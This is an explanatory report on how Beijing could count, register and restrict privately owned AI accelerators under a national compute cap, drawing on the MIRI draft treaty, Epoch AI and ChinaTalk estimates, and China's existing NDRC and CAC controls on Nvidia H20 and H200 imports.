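# How Beijing could bring privately owned AI chips under a national cap

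## What a national cap would ask of private chip owners

A national cap on AI computing power would limit how much AI hardware a whole country may hold or use. China has no such cap and, as of late November 2026, had not agreed to one. The idea comes from proposals for international agreements to slow or halt AI development. The proposals focus on hardware because AI chips are expensive, specialised and made by few companies, so governments can count them more easily than algorithms or expertise. A cap would be awkward for China domestically because private companies own much of the country's best AI hardware. To keep a promise to other governments, Beijing would have to make those companies stop buying chips or stop using some that they already have.

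### What the US–China talks have produced

The closest thing to a negotiation on the subject is the AI dialogue that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, which say they will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence" instead of AI because Trump dislikes the older term. Neither passage mentions hardware. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, whose earlier talks had yielded little, planned to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and an emergency line at the November round in Shenzhen.

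Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same week. Their understanding on AI, which Bessent announced afterwards, was that no major military operation should start without a human involved, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Neither report mentions a limit on computing power, and VOA quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

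Washington is meanwhile restricting Chinese computing power on its own. On 16 November the US Commerce Department published rules meant to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips outside the United States, and China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" in reply, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Given this protest at losing access to chips, Beijing seems unlikely to volunteer for a cap soon. Both governments would have to change their minds substantially before China adopted one, and advocates of a cap expect that only if leaders come to take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously.

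### What a cap would measure

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend. Accelerators differ so much in speed that a regulator learns little from counting them. The usual solution is to measure them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure and multiplies the result by the number of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* applies the same method to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. Roughly 1.5 million H20s come to about 224,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.15 each. Huawei's Ascend 910C comes to about 0.77.

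A cap measured in H100-equivalents could undercount some chips and overcount others. The H20 is weak at arithmetic but moves data to and from memory very quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference, the running of finished models for users. With an allowance of 1,000 H100-equivalents, a firm could keep 1,000 H100s or nearly 6,700 H20s, and a company that mostly serves a chatbot would do well to pick the H20s. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but rated speed may not match real performance. A company that owns Huawei's Ascend chips could fairly object that the official conversion overstates its computing power.

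The cap could apply to the chips companies own on a given date, the chips they buy, or the computing time they use. A regulator might count computing time in hours of H100 work or in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, notes that a threshold can be set in total FLOP or in FLOP per second. Total FLOP measures use, and FLOP per second measures hardware capacity.

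Many AI developers rent their computing power, and Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. A cap on chip holdings would therefore constrain the cloud company directly and its tenants only indirectly, through higher prices or cancelled contracts. A cap on chips inside China would also miss those that Chinese users rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, and about a million of these, more than a third, are rented abroad.

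The most important distinction is between limiting the chips companies hold and limiting the chips they buy. Suppose a country has two AI companies, a platform with 90,000 H100-equivalents and a startup with 10,000, and the government has promised other countries a ceiling of 80,000. If it bans all new purchases, the country still holds 100,000 the next day. The platform can still use all its chips for a single training run, while the startup has lost its main way of catching up. If the platform had been running its chips only half the time, it could double its computing by running them constantly. The ban would eventually bring the country down to the ceiling as chips wear out, which would take a year if a fifth of them fail annually. To comply sooner, the government would have to take 20,000 H100-equivalents out of use and decide how to divide that cut between the two companies.

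### What the published proposals would require

The fullest proposal so far comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This American nonprofit regards superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence. The treaty would bind governments, and each government would have to make the companies on its territory comply.

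The treaty's chip rules have a low threshold. They cover any accelerators, in one place or networked together, with a total capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this number by calculating how long an unmonitored cluster would need for a forbidden training run. At realistic efficiency, sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the level at which the treaty begins to require approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, above which it bans training. The rules also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Fourteen H20s, with 96 gigabytes each, exceed that limit even though their combined computing power equals only about two H100s.

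Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, the government must give an international technical body a register of every covered cluster, with the location, type and quantity of the chips and their serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. By the same deadline, the clusters must be in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. A large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to ship it to a bigger site and use it remotely, which Scher and colleagues think tolerable because cloud customers already work that way. The comparison is imperfect, because cloud customers chose the arrangement and a startup might find that the nearest big site belongs to a competitor.

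Once chips were on the register, their owner could not move or sell them without giving 14 days' notice and getting the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the body had certified its destruction. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power draw, ask the operator to declare what each machine is doing and rerun the declared work to see whether the results match. If these methods could not give enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off even if the company kept full legal title to them, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

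Scher and colleagues rejected the easier option of registering only new chips because, they argue, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. They would allow staged deadlines, however. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have ten days to declare their chips, those with more than 10,000 would have another thirty days, and smaller sites would have longer. In China, this would reach the biggest data centre owners first. They acknowledge that staging would give a government that wanted to cheat more chances to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

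The limits on training would restrict chip owners as much as the limits on hardware. By Scher and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ceiling. Training runs between a lower threshold and the ceiling would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

The MIRI draft does not cap how many AI chips a country may have. Its closest provision would let the treaty's governing council limit the yearly production of AI chips. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would ban developing any AI system with more than an agreed amount of computation. The difference matters a lot to private owners because a limit on each training run applies equally to every company, while a national cap has to be divided among them, so a larger quota for one leaves less for the others.

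The proposals are therefore useful models for counting and inspection, but they offer very little on division and not much on how a government would make a company obey. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves legal and commercial obstacles out of its analysis by design. Scher and colleagues suggest that Washington might rely on the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays compensation, but they do not look for a Chinese equivalent in their commentary on that article.

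### The companies and the regulators

Orders of this kind would first affect a few Chinese companies. ByteDance runs the short-video app Douyin and the Doubao chatbot. Alibaba is an e-commerce company with a large cloud business, its own Qwen models and a subsidiary, T-Head, that designs accelerators. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and also sells cloud computing. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous in early 2025 for strong models whose weights anyone could download. Moonshot, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models.

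Four state bodies have powers that could affect privately owned chips. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, approves purchases of foreign accelerators. It also oversees the approval of large investment projects and the review of their energy use, so it can block a data centre before construction starts. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can order a company to suspend an online service or pull an app from the stores. It also reviews the security of technology bought by operators of critical infrastructure, and companies must register public chatbots with it. The CAC doubles as the office of a Communist Party commission, which gives it more influence than its legal powers alone would.

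The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces competition law. It can block mergers, order a firm to stop abusing a dominant market position and fine it up to 10 percent of the previous year's sales. That law does not cover how many chips a firm owns, so SAMR would help with a cap mainly by putting pressure on firms. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses telecommunications businesses, including companies that sell data centre services, and sets technical standards. Of the four, it is probably the best placed to run a register, since it already deals with the sites where the chips are kept. None of them has announced a limit on how many accelerators a company can own, and lawmakers created these powers for other purposes.

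### The steps any scheme needs

Whichever body took charge, it would face the same five tasks.

1. **Count.** The state needs a list of accelerators by owner, site and type, converted into one unit. It has to settle what counts as held. Epoch AI points out that weeks or months can pass between the delivery of chips and the day a cluster starts work, so a count of deliveries and a count of running machines would give different totals.
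2. **Stop growth.** Officials have to block additions, both imported and domestic. Import approvals cover only the imported chips, and Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while the country built up its own chip industry. A ban that ignored Huawei and T-Head would leave the main source of growth open. This is the one step the state could begin without a full count.
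3. **Restrict holdings.** If the total already exceeds the cap, some chips must go out of use. The owner might switch them off under seal or sell them abroad, or the state might take them over, through requisition or otherwise.
4. **Divide.** Someone must set each company's quota, and decide whether a cloud company's quota covers the startups that rent from it.
5. **Check.** Companies that lose chips under a cap have every reason to hide some, and foreign governments would not take Beijing's word that none had. Checking means letting inspectors, possibly American ones, into private data centres to see what the machines are doing, and for an AI company that is close to showing a rival its research.

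## What the firms hold and how the state could count it

Few public estimates of China's AI hardware break the national total down by company. Epoch AI assigns chips to Google, Microsoft and a few other American owners, but it groups all mainland Chinese buyers together and has left that breakdown for later work. ChinaTalk sorts China's chips by origin. Estimating what ByteDance or Tencent has requires piecing together leaked orders, spending plans and company accounts, which measure different things. Beijing could get much better figures because it can demand records, though some gaps would remain.

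### The national total

ChinaTalk's median estimates add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside mainland China. Chinese chip designers supplied about 904,000 of these, foreign companies legally sold about 460,000, and smugglers brought in about 452,000. The smuggling figure is the least certain, with a 90 percent range from about 194,000 to 1.3 million. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 smuggling estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of a plot at the American server maker Supermicro to sell Nvidia hardware to China.

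Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, and that official Nvidia sales since 2022 total about 400,000. ChinaTalk's figures for legal sales are close to Epoch AI's, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk took most of its sales numbers from Epoch AI. Both organisations count chips sold, and ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have since burned out, which a government trying to prove that it was under a ceiling would want to do.

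### Orders, deliveries and running machines

There can be long gaps between a company ordering a chip, receiving it and plugging it in, as the rush for Nvidia's H20 in early 2025 shows. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent expected Washington to restrict the chip, and according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, which republished a Nikkei Asia report, they asked Nvidia for about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. One of Nikkei's sources valued the rush orders at more than $12 billion. The Information reported at least $16 billion of orders in the first three months of the year from a group of Chinese companies that included these three. Nvidia's sales in China over the whole previous financial year were $17 billion.

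In April the US government began to require an export licence for the H20, and deliveries stopped short of the million. Nikkei's source said only that chips worth several billion dollars had arrived. Other estimates allow a rough check. ChinaTalk counts 1.5 million H20s delivered from the chip's launch in 2024 to April 2025, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts legal deliveries of all Nvidia chips in 2024 at about a million. Even if all of those were H20s, at least half a million more arrived in early 2025. At about $12,000 each, based on $12 billion for a million chips, they were worth about $6 billion, which fits the source's account. Half a million H20s come to about 75,000 H100-equivalents, against 150,000 for the full order. An official who compiled a register from order books that March could therefore have counted twice as many chips as were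 delivered.

Delivered chips may also sit in boxes. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, a large American cloud company, took about three months to get new chips running in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of that year. A cap on holdings would have to include chips still in boxes, but a cap on computing time could ignore them until they were running.

### What is known about each company

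ByteDance has attracted the most reporting. It spent 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2025 and planned to spend 100 billion yuan, about $14 billion, on Nvidia's H200 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which relies on the South China Morning Post. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the reported H20 orders. It equals about $12 billion, which is one source's minimum for the rush orders of all three platforms together, and Nvidia filled only part of those. The figure may include chips for ByteDance's data centres in Southeast Asia and Europe, or orders that Nvidia never filled. Either way, it can't be converted into a number of chips in China.

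ByteDance's spending plans for 2026 are even less useful for counting chips. In January, Tech Digest's *TikTok parent company targets $23 billion AI spend* (2026) reported a preliminary capital spending budget of 160 billion yuan, about half of it for advanced chips, and a trial purchase of 20,000 H200s. That half is less than the 100 billion yuan that ByteDance was supposedly going to spend on H200s alone. In May, according to Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026), the company raised the budget by at least a quarter and shifted more of it towards domestic chips. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* attributes part of the rise to higher memory chip prices, so the extra money would not buy a proportional amount of computing power. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* then reported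 discussions of 400 to 500 billion yuan for the same year and warned that ByteDance revises such figures at least every quarter.

Alibaba and Tencent are listed companies and publish their capital spending. Alibaba reported 126 billion yuan for the year to March 2026, and Tencent reported 79.2 billion yuan for 2025. These totals include buildings and ordinary servers, so they don't show how much each company spent on AI chips. For American companies, Epoch AI works around this problem by using analysts' estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's revenue, but it has no comparable figures for Alibaba or Tencent.

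ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, has sold about 470,000 accelerators, equal to 70,500 H100s, but does not say how many Alibaba kept for its own data centres. The News International's *China’s tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. But Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are now moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers, according to four people quoted in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

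DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators at a data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia, according to Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*, which draws on Bloomberg. Huawei expects to make only a few hundred thousand of these chips this year and has other customers, so the order could take more than a year to fill. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run finished models. It still trains on Nvidia chips, but the report does not give their number. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* says the 160,000 chips are only part of a build-out that could reach a gigawatt. Neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk gives an estimate for Moonshot.

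| Company | Date | Chips | Stage | Source | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together | Early 2025 | About 1 million H20s (150,000 H100-equivalents) | Requested; perhaps half delivered | KrASIA | Split among the three companies; number delivered |
| ByteDance | 2025 | Nvidia chips worth 85 billion yuan | Reportedly bought | Tom's Hardware | Chip types, number and location |
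| ByteDance | January 2026 | 20,000 H200s (about 20,000 H100-equivalents) | Planned trial purchase | Tech Digest | Needs approval from two governments |
| Alibaba | 2026 | About 470,000 T-Head chips (70,500 H100-equivalents) | Sold by its subsidiary | ChinaTalk | Share that Alibaba itself uses |
| Tencent | Plan for 2027 | Nvidia chips worth at least 30 billion yuan | Planned, now under revision | The News International | How much Tencent will move to domestic chips |
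| DeepSeek | September 2026 | At least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | Planned | Mint | Huawei's output; existing Nvidia chips not included |
| Moonshot | 2026 | No estimate | Unknown | ChinaTalk, Epoch AI | Everything, including whether it owns or rents |

Not one row gives the number of chips a company has installed.

### Owning, leasing and renting

A company that uses an accelerator may or may not own it. If it buys the chip, it can keep it in its own building or rent space for it in someone else's data centre, whose operator then houses a machine it does not own. It can also lease a server from a finance company that remains the legal owner, or rent time from a cloud provider. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a report on AI computing services by a research institute under MIIT, describes a further step in which providers sell a finished task, such as a training job or a quantity of generated text.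 The customer then has no reason to know which chip was used.

A regulator could count chips by legal title, by location or by use, and each choice would produce a different list. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts by ownership, loosely defined. It warns that outside investors may own part of the hardware it assigns to a technology company, often through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle (a company set up to hold a single project). Suppose ByteDance and a group of investors set up such a vehicle to buy 50,000 H100s, and ByteDance signs a long contract for all the computing time. ByteDance would hold title to none of the chips. If quotas followed title, platforms would set up vehicles like this within months, so a workable rule would have to assign chips to whichever company decides what they run.

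The listed parents of Alibaba and Tencent are registered in the Cayman Islands, while mainland operating companies hold the licences, employ the staff and usually own the equipment. Group accounts combine them all, so Alibaba's 126 billion yuan figure does not show which subsidiary owns what. An order from Beijing would have to name the operating company, and a group with several could sell chips from one to another.

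Nikkei reported in 2025 that Chinese companies were exploring overseas affiliates and partnerships with telecom operators to get hardware, which would add more companies to the chain between a chip's owner and its user. DeepSeek may be a simple example, since some of the chips it uses could belong to companies of the hedge fund behind it. A register would therefore need to record at least each chip's legal owner, the group that controls it and its location.

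### Declarations by the companies

The easiest way to start would be to order every owner to submit a list of its chips. Officials did something similar on a small scale before deciding on H200 imports, when they met ByteDance and other companies to ask how many chips they needed, according to Tom's Hardware. Declarations are the only practical source for facts that aren't recorded elsewhere, such as whether a chip is in use, in storage or broken.

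The form would have to require chip models and serial numbers, and officials would do the conversion to a common measure of computing power. Tesla told investors in 2025 that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training but did not explain how it had calculated the figure, so Epoch AI had to accept it as stated. Serial numbers would also prevent double counting if a landlord, a leasing company and a tenant each reported the same machine, but they would not reveal a machine that all three left out. Smaller owners, such as universities and regional cloud companies, might fail to report because they had not heard of the rule.

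### Supplier and customs records

Domestic chips should be the easiest to count, because their makers know what they have sold. ChinaTalk was able to work out the sales of some of the smaller Chinese designers largely from company reports, and Beijing could ask Huawei for its customer list. The domestic share is also growing. In a Bloomberg survey of 60 Chinese executives (Gao 2026, *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*), respondents expected to spend 46 percent of their accelerator budgets on domestic products over the following year, up from 30 percent. The executives worked in software, finance, manufacturing and retail, so the survey may not reflect the platforms' plans.

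Sales records are also an imperfect guide to who holds the chips. A company that designs chips for its own use may never record a sale. This matters for Alibaba and perhaps soon for ByteDance, which is developing two accelerators with the American designer Broadcom and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The first buyer is often a server assembler that sells the finished machine to someone else. Invoices can also show the wrong country. Nikkei noted that customers with billing addresses in Singapore provided 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, while goods shipped there provided less than 2 percent.

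Customs officers could list legal imports by importer, but their records would not show smuggled chips, which make up about a quarter of ChinaTalk's total for the mainland. Epoch AI believes most of these travelled through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies elsewhere in Asia, and it does not know how much their buyers overlap with the companies that buy officially. Repair shops might be a better place to find smuggled chips. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of them, so their owners must rely on Chinese engineers, and Beijing could require those engineers to check serial numbers against the register.

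### Data-centre filings and electricity

The filings that developers submit for project and energy review can identify the site, the developer and the planned power supply, but the developer may not own the chips, and may not have chosen them when it files. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's draft *Standards for Construction of Artificial Intelligence Computing Center* sets its strictest efficiency limit for new projects that use more than 30,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, which suggests the scale that interests energy officials. That is a constant 28 megawatts when converted at the heat value of electricity, or enough for roughly 16,000 H100s. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers clusters a thousand times smaller, some of which would fit in an office.

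Electricity meters could help find undeclared sites and check that chips ordered to stay off were off. Estimating the number of chips from power use is harder. CoreWeave disclosed 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI used those figures to estimate about 1,470 watts for each newly added chip, including its share of the rest of the server and network. Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's newer B200 is 2,080 watts. A hall that draws 100 megawatts could therefore contain about 68,000 H100s, or about 48,000 B200s with the computing power of 120,000 H100s.

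Estimating computing power from electricity use works well if the chip types are known. Epoch AI checked its estimate for CoreWeave against the ratio of computing power to electricity at another data centre, and the two results differed by about 6 percent. The error would be larger in China, where data centres often hold several generations of Nvidia and domestic chips beside ordinary servers. A company could hide a few thousand accelerators in a big cloud data centre, where their electricity use would look like a normal rise in demand.

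### Official surveys and identifier codes

The government already publishes a national figure for AI computing power. A speech on the National Data Administration's website put it at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article. One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The comment does not give the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 performs about one PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and about two in 8-bit, so the total could equal 1.6 million or 0.8 million H100-equivalents. The higher figure is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside the mainland. Neither figure would help to set a quota for ByteDance, because both are national totals.

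A system of identifier codes might eventually help more. In 2025 MIIT published a plan to link the country's computing resources so that customers can find spare capacity. CAICT explains that each resource would carry a code giving its type, location, specification and network path. The plan aims for a fairly complete set of standards and codes by 2026 and basic nationwide links by 2028. It applies to "public" computing power, which seems to mean capacity that owners offer to outside users, so it would not cover the chips that ByteDance uses to recommend videos.

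Beijing's draft standard is more detailed. It defines a compute identifier as a unique code that includes the city, industry, company, data centre, computing capacity and power consumption. It also says a centre's management software should be able to collect each device's ID, model, location and configuration, and whether it is switched on. This information is close to what a register needs. However, the draft applies only to newly built centres, and the "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, which companies may choose to follow.

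The identifier can also refer to a virtual resource, such as a slice of a cluster, so one code need not correspond to one chip. The device data would stay in the operator's own system. But the draft asks centres to open interfaces for regional coordination, including the collection of monitoring data, so officials could probably connect a register to them later without much new engineering. Alibaba's cloud subsidiary and the three state telecom operators helped write the draft, which suggests that the industry will accept this much disclosure when the purpose is to sell spare capacity. They might be less willing if the same data determined how many chips they could keep.

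### Matching the records

The most promising approach would be to compare these records. Suppose Huawei reported selling 650,000 Ascend 910Cs in China, which is ChinaTalk's estimate, and owners declared 600,000. Officials would know that 50,000 chips, about 38,000 H100-equivalents, were unaccounted for. They could ask Huawei who had bought them, then ask the buyers whether the chips were broken, in storage, resold or hidden. Lenders could provide another check. Epoch AI notes that companies may pledge AI clusters as security for loans, and a bank would normally want a list of what it could seize.

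This comparison would not reveal smuggled chips because no supplier in China recorded their sale. Beijing would have to find them through inspections, electricity data, repair shops and informers. Even a good register might therefore include nearly all of the domestic chips, most of the legal imports and an unknown share of the smuggled ones. If ChinaTalk's medians are right and officials missed half of the smuggled chips, the count would fall short by about 226,000 H100-equivalents, or 12 percent of the mainland total. That shortfall could be larger than the cut a treaty required.

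### Why companies would misreport

Whether a company reports too few chips or too many would depend on how the state used the numbers. If officials ordered everyone above a fixed limit to switch chips off, companies would want a low count. If each company's quota were a percentage of what it held on a certain date, they would want a high one, and might declare broken chips or buy more before the count. The H20 episode suggests that they would buy, since an executive told Nikkei that every major Chinese technology company had stockpiled the chip because the curb was widely expected. Beijing would do better to choose a date before it announces the scheme.

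Companies with smuggled chips have a stronger reason to keep quiet. Nvidia and the server makers could trace each serial number to its first buyer, so a list of the numbers would be evidence of how the chips got to China. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, that list would go to an international body in which the United States had a leading role, and the owner could face American sanctions. A company may also have ignored Chinese officials, who have urged technology firms not to use the H20. Ordinary commercial secrecy matters too, since rivals could use a startup's chip count to estimate how large a model it can train.

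Modest fines would not change this. Epoch AI assumes a high-end Nvidia chip costs at least $30,000, so 1,000 hidden chips are worth $30 million or more. If inspectors had a one in ten chance of finding and seizing them, hiding them would be profitable on average unless the fine exceeded nine times their value, which is at least $270 million. Such a fine would bankrupt a small startup, and companies would know that officials might hesitate to do that.

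A deduction from the company's quota might be more credible. If a platform lost ten chips of quota for each one it hid, hiding 1,000 would reduce its quota by 10,000, and officials would not have to argue about prices. The penalty would hurt ByteDance or Alibaba, which would have large quotas, but not an obscure cloud company that ran entirely on smuggled hardware and had no quota. Beijing could offer such owners a short amnesty to register chips without questions about their origin, then pay rewards to employees who reported any that remained unregistered. The amnesty would work only if owners believed that the United States would not get the serial numbers, but an international inspection body would probably insist on seeing them.

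## Import approvals and chip allotments already in use

Beijing can control companies' future chip purchases without a full register. It already decides how many Nvidia chips each large technology company may bring into the mainland, and officials reportedly influence who gets the output of China's own chip factories. These controls are the closest thing China has to a working quota system for accelerators, but they are meant to protect Chinese chipmakers and reduce dependence on American hardware, so they restrict foreign chips without limiting total computing power.

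### The internet regulator and the 2025 chips

The CAC acted first, summoning Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in the H20. American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips carry location tracking, and the CAC wanted Nvidia to show that the H20 had no back door. Nvidia denied that it had one. In August officials advised companies against buying the chip, especially for government or national security work.

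The next target was the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker card that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing it and cancel their orders. Some had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards. The CAC had announced the Nvidia summons, but it published neither the August advice nor the September instruction.

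It is hard to tell how much the September instruction changed. *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, says that big Chinese companies had shown little interest in the 6000D because they thought it too expensive for what it could do and hoped that Washington would soon allow something better. The CAC may have cancelled orders that some buyers were glad to drop.

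Those hopes have since faded. Nvidia has discontinued the 6000D, and one of Reuters' sources said its price in China had doubled. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, which perform about as well as the 6000D, for delivery from early 2027. Telling the companies to cancel those orders would be a much harder test of the CAC's authority, because this time they badly want the chips.

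### The H200 from approval to delivery

Chinese officials had to decide how many of Nvidia's H200 chips to allow in, which a blanket ban would not have required. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, but it has nearly seven times the rated computing power of the H20, and Chinese developers want it for training. On 8 December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Chinese regulators then called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked them to estimate their demand.

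Beijing first responded by allowing the three companies to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, according to a Reuters report of 28 January 2026 cited in 聯合新聞網's *美中審批卡關 輝達推動H200晶片銷中相關時間軸*, a Taiwanese timeline of the H200 dispute. But officials were still settling the conditions, and the companies found the proposed terms too strict to place orders.

This may not have been a real approval. In July The Information wrote that in the preceding months Beijing had not yet let companies buy the chips. Most likely, officials approved the purchases in principle but attached conditions that kept companies from buying.

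No H200 chips reached China in the spring, although Washington issued the first licences in February and March. Nvidia stopped making the chip for China in March and moved the production capacity to its newer Vera Rubin hardware. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick blamed the delay on Chinese companies' difficulty in getting permission from their own government. He had an interest in blaming Beijing, and the Taiwanese timeline also mentions disagreements between the two governments over the terms of sale. By May about ten Chinese companies had American clearance but none had received a chip, according to earlier Reuters reporting cited in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

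In July the plan reappeared with a lower limit. The Information reported that Beijing would let its most important AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, buy fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, less than half of what they had requested early in the year. According to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), the companies could use the chips only for training, and only on public data. Trivium, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, would not treat the plan as settled until the chips had been paid for and delivered. Some H200s had already shipped by 14 July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US export control bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of them to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

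The first sizeable deliveries became public in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks, and other companies expected similar amounts, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times. Together the two deliveries were about 5 percent of the 400,000 reported in January and a tenth of the July ceiling.

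By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters report summarized in the Singaporean newspaper 联合早报 (*消息：北京未批大规模进口 约60万英伟达H200晶片暂存香港*). Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were being stored in Hong Kong. The figure of 10,000 per company is fairly solid, since the Financial Times and Reuters reported it three months apart.

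Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check on the total. The company reported $2.4 billion of sales to China under the licences in the quarter to 25 October, which is at most 80,000 chips at Epoch AI's minimum price of $30,000 each. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that the $2.4 billion also covers other products of the same generation. Some of the chips may also have stayed in Hong Kong, so the number that reached the mainland was probably well below 80,000.

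Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these products to China. Nvidia has not explained why or said whether the halt is permanent.

### How the NDRC approves an order

Companies usually buy H200s in servers of eight chips each. In August, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers they could order these servers again if the NDRC approved the purchase, according to *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, a summary of the Financial Times report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. TechRepublic says all server orders need this approval, which is given case by case. An allotment of 10,000 chips is therefore permission to buy about 1,250 servers.

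The order also needs an American licence, so a chip can lawfully enter the mainland only if both governments agree. It is unclear whether the buyer or the server maker applies to the NDRC, and whether the commission decides alone. MIIT, which also has a say in the chip industry, may be involved. Reuters asked both bodies about the H200 in November, and neither replied.

Much else about the procedure is unknown, including how long a decision takes, whether a refused company can appeal and whether an unused allotment lapses. Officials have not published criteria. Their reported motives conflict, because they want domestic chipmakers to have customers but don't want Chinese AI developers to fall too far behind American ones. Trivium calls the outcome a "just enough" policy. The phrase fits the compromise, but a company planning its next training run can't work out from it how many chips it will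 get.

The two conditions reported in July go further than anything the CAC had asked for, because they govern what a company does with a chip after buying it. The training condition reserves inference for Chinese processors, but it may accomplish little. Suppose a platform runs its chatbot on 10,000 old H100s and trains on another 10,000. If it receives 10,000 H200s, it can train on those and move the old training chips to the chatbot. It would then be obeying the condition while using twice as many Nvidia chips for inference. To prevent this, officials would have to restrict how the company uses all its chips.

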